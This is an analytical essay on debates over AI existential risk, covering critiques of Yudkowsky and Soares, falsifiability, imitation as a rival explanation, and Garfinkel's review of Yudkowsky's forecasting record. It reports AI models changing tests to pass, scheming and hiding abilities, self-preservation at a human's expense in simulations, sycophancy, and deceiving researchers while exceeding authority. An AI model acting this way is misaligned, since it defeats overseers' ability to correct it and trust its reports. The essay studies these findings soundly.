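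Collier's most damaging point is about how developers make AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow an AI rather than craft it, so nobody can put morals into it by hand and we should expect it to have strange goals. But Yudkowsky also expected strange goals when he thought programmers would craft AI. Collier adds that growing an AI from human writing might make its values less strange. Even AI's bad behaviour has often had an understandable cause. Chatbots, for example, flatter users because flattery keeps users coming back.

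In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms replies that the argument was always meant to hold for any architecture. Harms says the book discusses language models because readers know them, and because they show which tools developers have and how little those developers understand. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a page in the book's online supplement, illustrates this lack of understanding with SwiGLU, which researchers found through a kind of blind testing and which improves the networks behind language models. The paper that introduced SwiGLU doesn't explain why it works, and attributes its success to "divine benevolence".

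A theorist can reasonably draw the same conclusion from two different methods. A recipient who thinks two courier firms are unreliable can expect a parcel to get lost whichever one the sender chooses. But once the sender has chosen, the recipient should find out how many parcels that firm actually loses.

Some defenders think deep learning made the danger worse. One, commenting on Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because neural networks are so opaque. The same commenter considered language models slightly good news, since people may be able to read the reasoning of an AI that thinks in English. Another reader objected that networks are not opaque because developers can inspect and change every number in them, but developers can see the numbers without knowing what they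 do.

If deep learning was such bad news, the theorists should have been less worried before it, and there is some sign that they were. MIRI used to work on designing a safe AI, and its leaders now want governments to halt AI research. So events did change MIRI's views, making them more pessimistic, but Collier complains that good news doesn't seem to have a similar effect.

### The dispute over agent foundations

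Another version of the charge is about research. For years, MIRI and others worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. One topic was how an AI could be sure that a successor it built would keep the same goals. Researchers sometimes assumed that an AI had unlimited computing power, or that a strict boundary separated its decision-making from the outside world.

Critics within AI safety say researchers should have stopped studying idealized agents in the mid-2010s, when neural networks began to succeed at one task after another. Unlike idealized agents, networks have limited computing power, people can probe and alter their insides, and decision theory describes their behaviour poorly. Even a correct theorem about idealized agents would have been useless to anyone training a network. The critics suspect that researchers carried on because the puzzles are fun and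 experiments are tedious, and because arguments about idealized agents had first persuaded many of them to worry about AI.

Defenders reply that the critics mean something else by alignment. Stopping a chatbot from insulting people is useful, they say, but agent foundations was meant for a different problem, which is how to build an AI that could easily outsmart us and still would not harm us. Kuhn described disputes like this, in which each side thinks the other is working on the wrong problem.

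Not everyone involved overlooked machine learning. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, one participant says the easiest and fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasts this with what someone would build from the ground up with safety in mind. On this reading, agent foundations was a plan for building AGI more safely, rather than a forecast of how people would build it.

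This is a good answer to the charge of having missed neural networks, but companies took the fast route, and a safer design doesn't protect anyone if nobody builds it. Researchers who kept refining it risked working only on puzzles of their own making, which Lakatos had criticized in Carnap. That is a reason to doubt their judgement about which research would be useful, but not to doubt the danger, since losing a possible way to build safe AI should, if anything, make people more worried.

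### What could count against the thesis

Harms's reply raises the question of what evidence could count against the thesis that developers cannot reliably give a superhuman AI the goals they intend, whatever its architecture. In principle, a single superhuman AI with the intended goals would refute it. But nobody can run that test before such an AI exists, and if the thesis is true, the test would be fatal. Until then, people have to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

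Such evidence matters more for some of the theory's claims than for others. No AI's behaviour could refute the orthogonality thesis, which only says that a highly intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible. The claim that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power would lose support if AIs became very good at long tasks and still let people interrupt them, without any special training to do so. The claim about instilling goals would lose support if developers could correctly predict how a new model would behave in unfamiliar situations. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Vojta Kovarik says he would become more optimistic if developers made language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters.

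Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such tests. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for evidence from superintelligence itself. They are not neutral, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

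Yudkowsky has said that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Nobody can foresee the moves of the best chess programs, but everyone knows they will beat a human. People know this because they have seen such programs win countless games, and there is no such record for superintelligences. And an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also say where it will be next month. One reader of Barnett and colleagues defends the theory better by arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. The reader also complains that when researchers do produce an early example in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible.

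The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence that it is friendly, because developers trained it to seem that way. They add that an AI that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour like this. They give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of that, we assume they are being generous.

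Bad behaviour can be much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose that honest job applicants behave well at 99% of interviews and dishonest ones at 95%, because nearly everybody tries to make a good impression. An employer who starts with even odds should put the chance that an applicant is dishonest at 83% after bad behaviour, but still at 49% after good behaviour. But if bad behaviour makes dishonesty more probable, good behaviour must make it less probable, and many small changes add up. After a hundred good interviews, the chance of dishonesty is below 2%.

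This only works if the interviews are independent tests. If the applicant is waiting for the day when somebody leaves the safe open, we learn no more from the hundredth interview than from the first. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, often after giving it new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. MIRI can reply that none of those AIs had a chance to take over. Harms thinks AIs that clearly can't take over the world may not even consider it, because they would gain nothing by doing so. He finds it hard to say whether the first dangerous AI would therefore also be the first to scheme seriously.

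That is a sensible position, but it makes near-certainty harder to defend. If nobody knows how well current AI predicts the behaviour of a superintelligence, then both its failures and its good behaviour are uncertain evidence about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over, so their confidence must come mostly from the theoretical argument.

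### Barnett's argument about human values

In a 2023 essay, Barnett tries to hold MIRI to something it said before language models existed. In an old essay about wishes, Yudkowsky imagined asking a machine to get your mother farther from the centre of a burning building. The machine might grant the wish by hurling her out. You also want her alive and unhurt, but adding that to the wish still leaves out many other things you care about. MIRI often cited this complexity of human values as a reason alignment would be hard.

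Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, being able to specify them, and caring about them. An AI that only understands them might lie about them or say nothing. To specify them, it has to give people a usable judgement of how good or bad any outcome would be. Barnett argues that MIRI expected this to be hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, came close to doing it. Its answers to moral questions were about as sensible as an average person's, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

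He found support in Soares's own work. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the work included both specifying the right objective and making the AI pursue it.

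Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's preferences is a different problem from getting it into the AI's knowledge. He said his point about complicated wishes was that they make it harder to give an AI the right preferences, because developers have to instil something intricate.

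MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports both him and Yudkowsky. According to the agenda, even if a system is smart enough to work out the intended goal, its developers must still build it to pursue that goal. Yudkowsky told Barnett essentially the same thing six years later, so he didn't invent the distinction to explain away GPT-4. But the agenda also calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. It suggests that machines could learn them from data instead, which is roughly what happened. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has admitted that neither of them expected AI to become this good with language before it could match people at science.

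So Barnett seems to be right that MIRI considered specification a real difficulty, and that it has turned out easier than MIRI suggested. It is less clear how much this helps with alignment. One commenter on MIRI's side pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short description of human values, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that the person on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model is part of the AI that makes the decision. Another suggested having AIs write out their reasoning so that people can check it.

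The two sides can agree about GPT-4 and still disagree about how much it matters. In a hypothetical example, someone gives people a 30% chance of specifying the right values and, if they manage that, a 10% chance of making an AI care about them, so the overall chance of success is 3%. Learning that specification is solved raises this to 10%, which more than triples the chance of success but only lowers the chance of failure from 97% to 90%. Barnett can reasonably call this an important change, and MIRI can just as reasonably say that we are still probably doomed.

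The dispute then depends on whether current AI cares about anything, and the two sides can't easily agree on how to test that. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that GPT-4 might be faking its ethics, but that it is more plausible that its alignment carries over to new situations, as it might in a person. He adds that smarter AI won't necessarily be as easy to align. When he asked Soares what moral thinking people could do that models would not be able to do by 2028, Soares suggested a model trained only on writing from before 1990. Soares didn't expect it to think of the subtler proposals for what a superintelligence should do, such as finding out what people would want if they had thought about it more. But he said that even this would be only an indirect test.

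The best evidence for MIRI's distinction between knowing what is good and doing it comes from the harm that chatbots have done to vulnerable people. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe language models that encourage users' delusions, although the same models readily say that doing so is harmful and wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a less worrying explanation, that six hours into a conversation a model may have trouble using what it knows.

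### What the theory led people to expect

A theory passes Lakatos's test if its supporters predict new facts that are later observed. Early AI risk theorists expected capable AI to game its objectives, resist being switched off and deceive its overseers. Omohundro and Bostrom described such behaviour years before ChatGPT, so these are real predictions. Findings since 2025 are relevant to all three.

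Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had an early argument about whether an AI would game its objective. Hibbard had proposed that a superintelligence could learn what makes people happy from their faces, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recalls suggesting that it might instead fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by then machines would recognize human expressions better than people do, and wouldn't mistake a tiny picture for a person. He was right that AI would get good at such distinctions. But Yudkowsky's more general worry has held up well: he thought an AI would pursue signs of approval instead of what people wanted. In 2025, ChatGPT became very sycophantic after an update, as one would expect if training rewards answers that users like.

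Programming offers a clearer case. Developers check an AI's code by running tests. The supplement cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed these tests by writing code that didn't solve the problem, or by changing the tests. One user reported that the model apologized when caught, then cheated again in places harder to spot.

The evidence about shutdown and replacement comes mostly from simulations. According to the supplement, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, hid its abilities and schemed more than any model tested before it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, nine out of ten models from several companies acted as if they were willing to let a human die rather than accept an update. Anthropic reported that the released version of Opus 4 generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself and seldom took extreme actions, though more often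 than earlier models did.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

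These findings are roughly what the theorists described, but they don't fit Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. The AIs of 2025 and 2026 misbehaved while they were weak, and people caught them. Their misbehavior supports the claim that AI can acquire unintended goals, but counts against the expectation that people would get no warning.

### Imitation as a rival explanation

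These predictions give the theory little support if a rival explanation makes them too. The main rival explanation is that AI copies people. Barnett and colleagues go through the supplement's list of misbehaviour, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to "alien drives", and conclude that every item looks human. They note, for example, that an AI that praises Hitler has not invented anything, because Hitler was a real person.

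*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) develops this idea using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory, which divides human relationships into four kinds: sharing within a group, obeying or commanding, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. Sornette and colleagues see blackmail as a mixture of command and trade, an extreme form of bargaining between people with very unequal power. Treaties, debt negotiations and take-it-or-leave-it contracts contain milder versions, and the text used to train language models includes all of these. A model normally cooperates because most human writing describes cooperation. If researchers put it in a situation with high stakes and no good way out, it does what people in such situations have often done. Further training makes this less likely but doesn't remove what the model has learned.

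The table compares what the two explanations lead us to expect.

| Finding | If AI pursues goals it picked up in training | If AI imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and deception to avoid replacement in simulations | Expected | Expected, since stories and history are full of them |
| Faking success on programming tests | Expected, because training rewards passing | Possible, since people cheat too |
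| Sudden flattery after an update | Expected if the update rewarded approval | Flattery is human, but the sudden change needs another cause |
| A newer model oversteps its authority more than the last one | Expected if training rewarded finishing tasks | No clear prediction |
| Helpful behaviour in nearly all ordinary use | Expected, since training rewards that as well | Expected, since most writing is civil |

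The most alarming results, about blackmail and killing, are therefore the least useful for deciding between the explanations. Among the less dramatic results, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. Both models presumably learned from much the same human writing, so imitation alone doesn't explain the difference. But two evaluations at one company are not much evidence, and a model may exceed its authority through carelessness rather than in pursuit of a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that errors become less consistent over long tasks, which makes carelessness a more plausible explanation.

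The supplement also lists odd behaviour as evidence that AIs have inhuman minds, but some of it suggests the opposite. A chatbot that complains of hunger pangs or recalls a holiday with an ex-wife is obviously copying people. However, GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other language models rated highly. Imitation of human writing doesn't explain this well, but training a model to get high ratings from other models might. In another example, from the game Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them, which is very like Mickey's broom. This counts against Barnett's prediction that AI in the near future would not fail dramatically at such tasks, but it is a single anecdote about a model that may not have understood the game.

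Imitation can also explain nearly any behaviour after the event if the claim is only that AI acts like a human, because people have written about almost every kind of good and bad behaviour. Critics who call AI risk theory unfalsifiable should hold this explanation to the same standard. Sornette and colleagues at least imply that misbehaviour should occur in situations where human writing often contains it. Researchers could test this by removing the features that make a simulation resemble a familiar story. Misbehaviour should then become rare if AI mostly imitates, but should continue wherever it would help if AI is pursuing a goal. Researchers could also compare a model before and after it is trained on rewards, since imitation alone would not explain why that training made it misbehave more.

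Even if imitation explains everything, AI may still be dangerous. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human would also be a serious risk. Sornette and colleagues think AI could do great harm by using ordinary human strategies faster and on a larger scale, without the institutions that usually restrain people. The core risk thesis doesn't depend on alien goals, because an AI's unintended goals could be entirely human. But the imitation explanation does weaken MIRI's reasons for near-certainty, since a mind that learned from people should also have some of their kindness. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should also accept AI that is morally similar to them. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who at one point favour making humans more intelligent.

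### Evidence that alignment is getting easier

Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable and better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI made this progress by releasing models, noticing problems and fixing them in later versions, without finding a general solution to alignment. Collier mentions Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist in 2023, and says such open hostility has since become extremely rare. Harms replies that other things can go wrong too, and that a good job of alignment would not produce chatbots that praise Hitler or quietly disable tests. He offered to bet that alignment researchers don't consider the problem solved even for present models.

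GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side. OpenAI trained a more capable model that was less honest about its actions, so the improvement Barnett and colleagues describe doesn't come automatically with each new version. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing and held the model back. It released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. Optimists hope for this kind of trial and error, which depends on problems appearing in tests and on a company being willing to delay a product.

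*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in August 2026, reports an encouraging result. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this carries over to larger models, AI could speed up research on the alignment problems it creates, along with other kinds of work.

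Someone who thinks AI only imitates people would have expected this result, because better examples and corrections should change what it imitates. Someone who accepts the core risk thesis in its moderate form should find it good news, though it covers only small models and failures that researchers already know how to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it changes nothing, because they write in the supplement that current methods can really train only for "nice surface behavior", and success at that would include removing measured failures.

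Researchers could test whether the improvement is superficial by reducing a failure in one set of situations, then looking for it in very different ones not used in training. Repeated failures there would support MIRI's view, but if the failure stayed away, even in larger models and in situations where misbehaving would benefit the model, the improvement would be hard to call superficial. For their theory to be progressive in Lakatos's sense, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say before such an experiment which result they expect, and accept that the opposite result would make them less certain of doom.

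## How far a theorist's past errors should lower trust in their judgement

Few people who worry about AI have worked through the whole theoretical case for near-certain doom. Many worry more because they have heard that Yudkowsky, who has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone, expects everyone to die. His mistakes about the route to AGI should matter more to them than to a reader who has checked the case step by step.

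### Arguments and probabilities

According to *Epistemic deference*, deferring to someone seems to require that you don't know the full story, which includes the reasoning of people who take other positions. Once you know it, "arguments screen off authority". For example, a notorious cheat's reputation doesn't matter if the cheat shows you a proof and you can follow every line, but it is almost all you have to judge by if the cheat tells you which horse will win tomorrow.

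A theorist's past errors should lower trust more in claims that are harder for others to check. Anyone can examine the comparison with evolution behind the claim that developers can't reliably instill goals, and look for its weak points. But a 95% chance of extinction depends on how Yudkowsky weighs dozens of considerations, and nobody else can repeat that weighing exactly.

Most people consider a theorist's arguments and also defer to the theorist to some extent. One commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* suggested that people may read the arguments on each side and then leave the weighing to Yudkowsky, because of his status, confidence or writing style. Another said they would probably have ignored a post called "AGI Ruin" by a stranger, but read Yudkowsky's carefully, mostly because of his record and writing ability. Trusting someone enough to read them takes only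 an hour or two, and the reader can still reject everything, so bad forecasts are a much better reason to doubt Yudkowsky's probabilities than to stop reading him.

### Garfinkel's six examples

Garfinkel published his case in June 2022, a couple of months after Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that humanity would almost certainly fail to survive AI and should try to "die with dignity". Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him.

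Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called "still extremely high". People who put the risk at 4% and people who put it at 99% can agree that the problem deserves serious attention. He thought the difference still mattered, because people who overestimate the risk may neglect other dangers, become needlessly anxious, and make the whole field look irrational.

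He gave six examples from Yudkowsky's past. The last column of the table gives the main reply to each in the comments.

| Yudkowsky's prediction or conduct | Garfinkel's label | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | Fairly clear-cut | He was about 20 or younger, and has disowned his early views |
| His own small team would build AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Fairly clear-cut | He called the date a guess |
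| AI progress would be sudden, confined to one project, and cheap in computing power | Somewhat disputable | It may still turn out to be sudden |
| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Somewhat disputable | They were good enough |
| Coherence arguments were forceful | Somewhat disputable | Critics misunderstood how he used them |
| He has not taken this mixed record into account | About the record as a whole | He has written at length about his early mistakes |

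The nanotechnology in the first example would have built things, including weapons, atom by atom. Yudkowsky wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and wanted superintelligence to arrive before the nanotechnology did. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. He considers the example relevant despite its age because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

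The second prediction dates from 2001. Around then the institute was also designing a programming language called Flare, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in another language. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, found the idea behind Flare ludicrous at the time and says hardly any effort went into the language.

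The two examples about arguments are less useful. Yudkowsky recalls that he put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the arguments were fine and that 50% was probably too low. Nothing has happened since to settle the disagreement. Someone can count Yudkowsky's estimate as an error only after judging the arguments, and anyone who can do that has little need to defer to others. The example about coherence arguments has the same problem.

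One commenter wanted to add Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement really occurs, is obviously correct. Christiano objected that this is not a matter of track record, since Yudkowsky's essays on it seem as reasonable now as they did then. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to be as sure of many worlds as he was that the Earth goes round the Sun.

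### Old errors and disowned ones

Habryka complained that about half of the examples were more than fifteen years old. He compared the nanotechnology prediction to an old school essay, and said that when he was at school he believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel rejected the comparison, arguing that many teenagers have silly opinions, but very few decide that a technology is about to kill everyone, then found an organization and spend years of their working lives on it.

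Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, agreed that this was unusual but thought it reflected well on Yudkowsky, because holding an alarming belief and doing nothing about it is worse. He may be right about Yudkowsky's character, but acting on a belief doesn't make it more accurate, and accuracy is what matters to someone deciding whether to defer to him.

Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before about 2002. One commenter thought the errors should count for less because they were twenty years old, but not because Yudkowsky had disowned them: "If EY gets to disavow his mistakes, so does everyone else." Habryka answered that it matters what someone learns from a mistake. We would trust Yudkowsky less if he had said he was merely unlucky and would make the same prediction again.

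Garfinkel looked for an essay in which Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake taught him about forecasting, but did not find one. Bensinger pointed to about 20,000 words that Yudkowsky wrote about his early errors, with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Habryka quoted a passage and read it as a plain admission that Yudkowsky had known nothing about cognitive biases or about putting probabilities on things. But Garfinkel had the impression that the essays on early errors mostly explain why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of misaligned AI. If so, Yudkowsky was correcting a belief about AI in them, not the habit of overconfidence that Garfinkel was criticizing.

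Another objection was that our survival is not evidence against a prediction of extinction, because no one would be left to notice if it had come true. A reader answered with a story in which survival does count as evidence. Terrorists have tied you up next to your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, Eli says there is probably a bomb in the light fixture too. The objector mostly conceded the point.

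### Hits as well as misses

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a complete survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. Such a survey would not be easy to carry out. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that Yudkowsky implies he has an excellent record while avoiding the kind of forecast that anyone could score.

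In the comments there, Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson in their 2008 debate on how optimistic to be about AI progress and on whether general methods would beat specialized engineering. But he thought Yudkowsky had done badly on the debate's subject, whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. Another commenter, Zack Davis, recalled that Hanson had expected programs that could use Cyc, the hand-entered database, well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved that wrong. Davis nevertheless warned that deciding afterwards whose worldview fits events better is far too subjective to count as a forecasting record.

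Some of these disputes are settled by later events. In 2022 Habryka argued that a team of about ten people might still keep up with the big AI companies. Ten months later Davis counted roughly 290 contributors listed for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had become more doubtful of the idea in general.

Yudkowsky also has at least one forecasting success that doesn't depend on interpretation. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded both their forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, including a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. Christiano gave a gold medal an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results in July 2025, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes. Since Yudkowsky had considered this at least twice as likely, a neutral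 observer should roughly double the odds of his view of AI progress against Christiano's. This is only one result, and it isn't evidence about what goals AI will have.

Yudkowsky's defenders say his greatest success was worrying about AI before almost anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* project, compares him to the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war but foresaw the atomic bomb and its danger to humanity years before others. Some researchers have become less convinced of sudden takeoff, but Gwern argues that most of their organizations would not exist without Yudkowsky, so anyone who counts their later doubts against him should also count their original conversion in his favour.

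Garfinkel replied with the hypothetical case of a forecaster who, in 2020, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but to something much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster noticed something important but was probably still overconfident. Being early can even be a bad sign, because someone who needs less evidence for a conclusion can reach it sooner. Another commenter added that a person who tends to expect doom will spend more time looking for sources of it, and so is more likely to find one that others have missed.

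These replies seem right to me about probabilities, but Yudkowsky still gets the kind of credit Szilard does, because anyone who had listened to him in 2005 would have started thinking about AI much sooner than the experts of the day recommended.

### Ngo's correction and Shah's reply

Ngo thought Garfinkel misunderstood the purpose of deference. People who never say anything bold have no embarrassing errors, he argued, so original thinkers will inevitably have mixed track records. He wrote that for questions as large as the future of AI, knowing which ideas to take seriously matters much more than knowing exact probabilities. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but advised correcting for it and then giving the corrected worldview a good deal of weight.

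Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker may still give unreliable probabilities. Nearly everyone in his audience already took AI risk seriously, and the remaining question was whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or to 99%.

Shah, meanwhile, called Ngo's position "overly research-centric". Researchers need ideas, but people who hand out money or advise on careers have to act on the numbers. One of his examples was an organization devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more work. Ngo used it to show how little the numbers matter. He supposed that the value of the organization depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives these 90%, and Ngo and everyone else in the field give them 10%. Someone who pays Yudkowsky no special attention will use 0.1. Someone who follows Ngo's advice halves Yudkowsky's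 90%, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives the rest to everyone else:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organization now looks about twice as valuable, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision in such an uncertain field.

This calculation also shows that Ngo and Garfinkel differ little when they need only a single probability. If we keep the 90% and halve Yudkowsky's weight instead, we get 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22, almost the same answer.

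Shah thought Ngo's method was flawed and argued that we should compare one action with another, in which case the differences can reach several orders of magnitude. Suppose one person is 70% sure that deworming children is a good use of charity money and another is 50% sure. By Ngo's reasoning they differ by a factor of only 1.4, yet one of them may think deworming is vastly better than the alternatives.

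His earlier example was that preventing a deadly pandemic does little for the long-term future if AI kills everyone anyway. Someone who puts the chance of doom from AI at 50% should therefore halve the value of such work, while someone at 99.99% should divide it by 10,000. Shah had the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. That would reduce the gap between the two discounts from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of 10.

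Whether Shah is right depends on whether the theorist's estimate of the work's value is extremely low or extremely high. If we give the 99.99% figure 30% of the weight and the 50% figure the rest, the chance of surviving AI is 35% instead of 50%. Pandemic work then loses less than a third of its value, instead of becoming 5,000 times less valuable. But suppose a theorist thinks some project would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and everyone else thinks it would cut it by 0.01. With 30% of the weight on the theorist, the expected cut is about 3 points. With only 3%, it is still about 0.3 points, thirty times everyone else's estimate. So averaging limits the influence of a theorist who says other people's work is nearly worthless, but a theorist who claims a large enough benefit can dominate the result even with very little weight.

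Ngo proposed that instead of averaging across worldviews, we should work out a plan under each one and then find a compromise between the plans, for example by giving each worldview a share of the money. A theorist with 3% of the trust would then control about 3% of the budget, whatever he promised. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that the shares would matter a lot. Cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the resources, and a list of past errors like the one Garfinkel compiled is the kind of evidence that could justify such a cut. Ngo would rather judge people by how well their past advice worked out. He thought Yudkowsky did well by that measure, because people began technical work on alignment earlier than they otherwise would have. Shah agreed that this was probably good on balance, but had heard machine learning researchers dismiss the whole subject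 as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

A commenter on Ngo's later essay *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* rejected trusting or distrusting a worldview as a whole, because worldviews are usually "local", covering a few topics in detail and little else. We might then listen to Yudkowsky about the goals of a superhuman AI and to somebody else about chips. This is sensible when a theorist stays quiet about other topics, but Yudkowsky was also confident about the path to AGI, so we can still learn something about his confidence from his errors there.

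### What Garfinkel would change

After the discussion, Garfinkel added a comment about what he had got right and wrong. He conceded that his main claim, about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, went beyond his evidence, because he had shown some bad forecasts without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He wrote that in a second version he would either defend the claim properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also state more clearly that very high confidence in a sudden takeoff was unjustified at the time, whether or not one eventually happens. He would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or drop it.

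He said he had picked the first examples that came to mind. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. When he realized he couldn't show that the examples were typical, he labelled them as selected rather than do a full survey. Habryka objected that the two clearest examples come from the same very early stage, so they hardly show a pattern across a career.

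Garfinkel stood by the rest. He still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he thought people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers. Bensinger agreed about public discussion but disliked how Garfinkel had done it.

### What one error does to a hearer's belief

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a theorist's error about the path to AGI should matter to someone who defers to them. Suppose this person gives the core risk thesis a 30% probability on other grounds, and the theorist then says it is true. The person thinks the theorist is equally likely to be reliable (right 80% of the time) or uninformative (right 50% of the time).

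If the thesis is true, the chance that the theorist affirms it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If it is false, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. After hearing the theorist, the hearer should believe the thesis with probability

0.3 × 0.65 ÷ (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.44

Now the hearer learns that the theorist was wrong about the path to AGI. A reliable theorist makes such an error 20% of the time and an uninformative one 50% of the time, so the probability that this theorist is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25) = 0.29. Repeating the first calculation with 0.29 gives a probability of 0.38 for the thesis. The table applies the model to other track records.

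| What the hearer knows about the theorist | Chance the theorist is reliable | Core risk thesis |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| One error | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Two independent errors | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Four independent errors | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| One error and one hit | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| One error and two hits | 0.51 | 0.45 |

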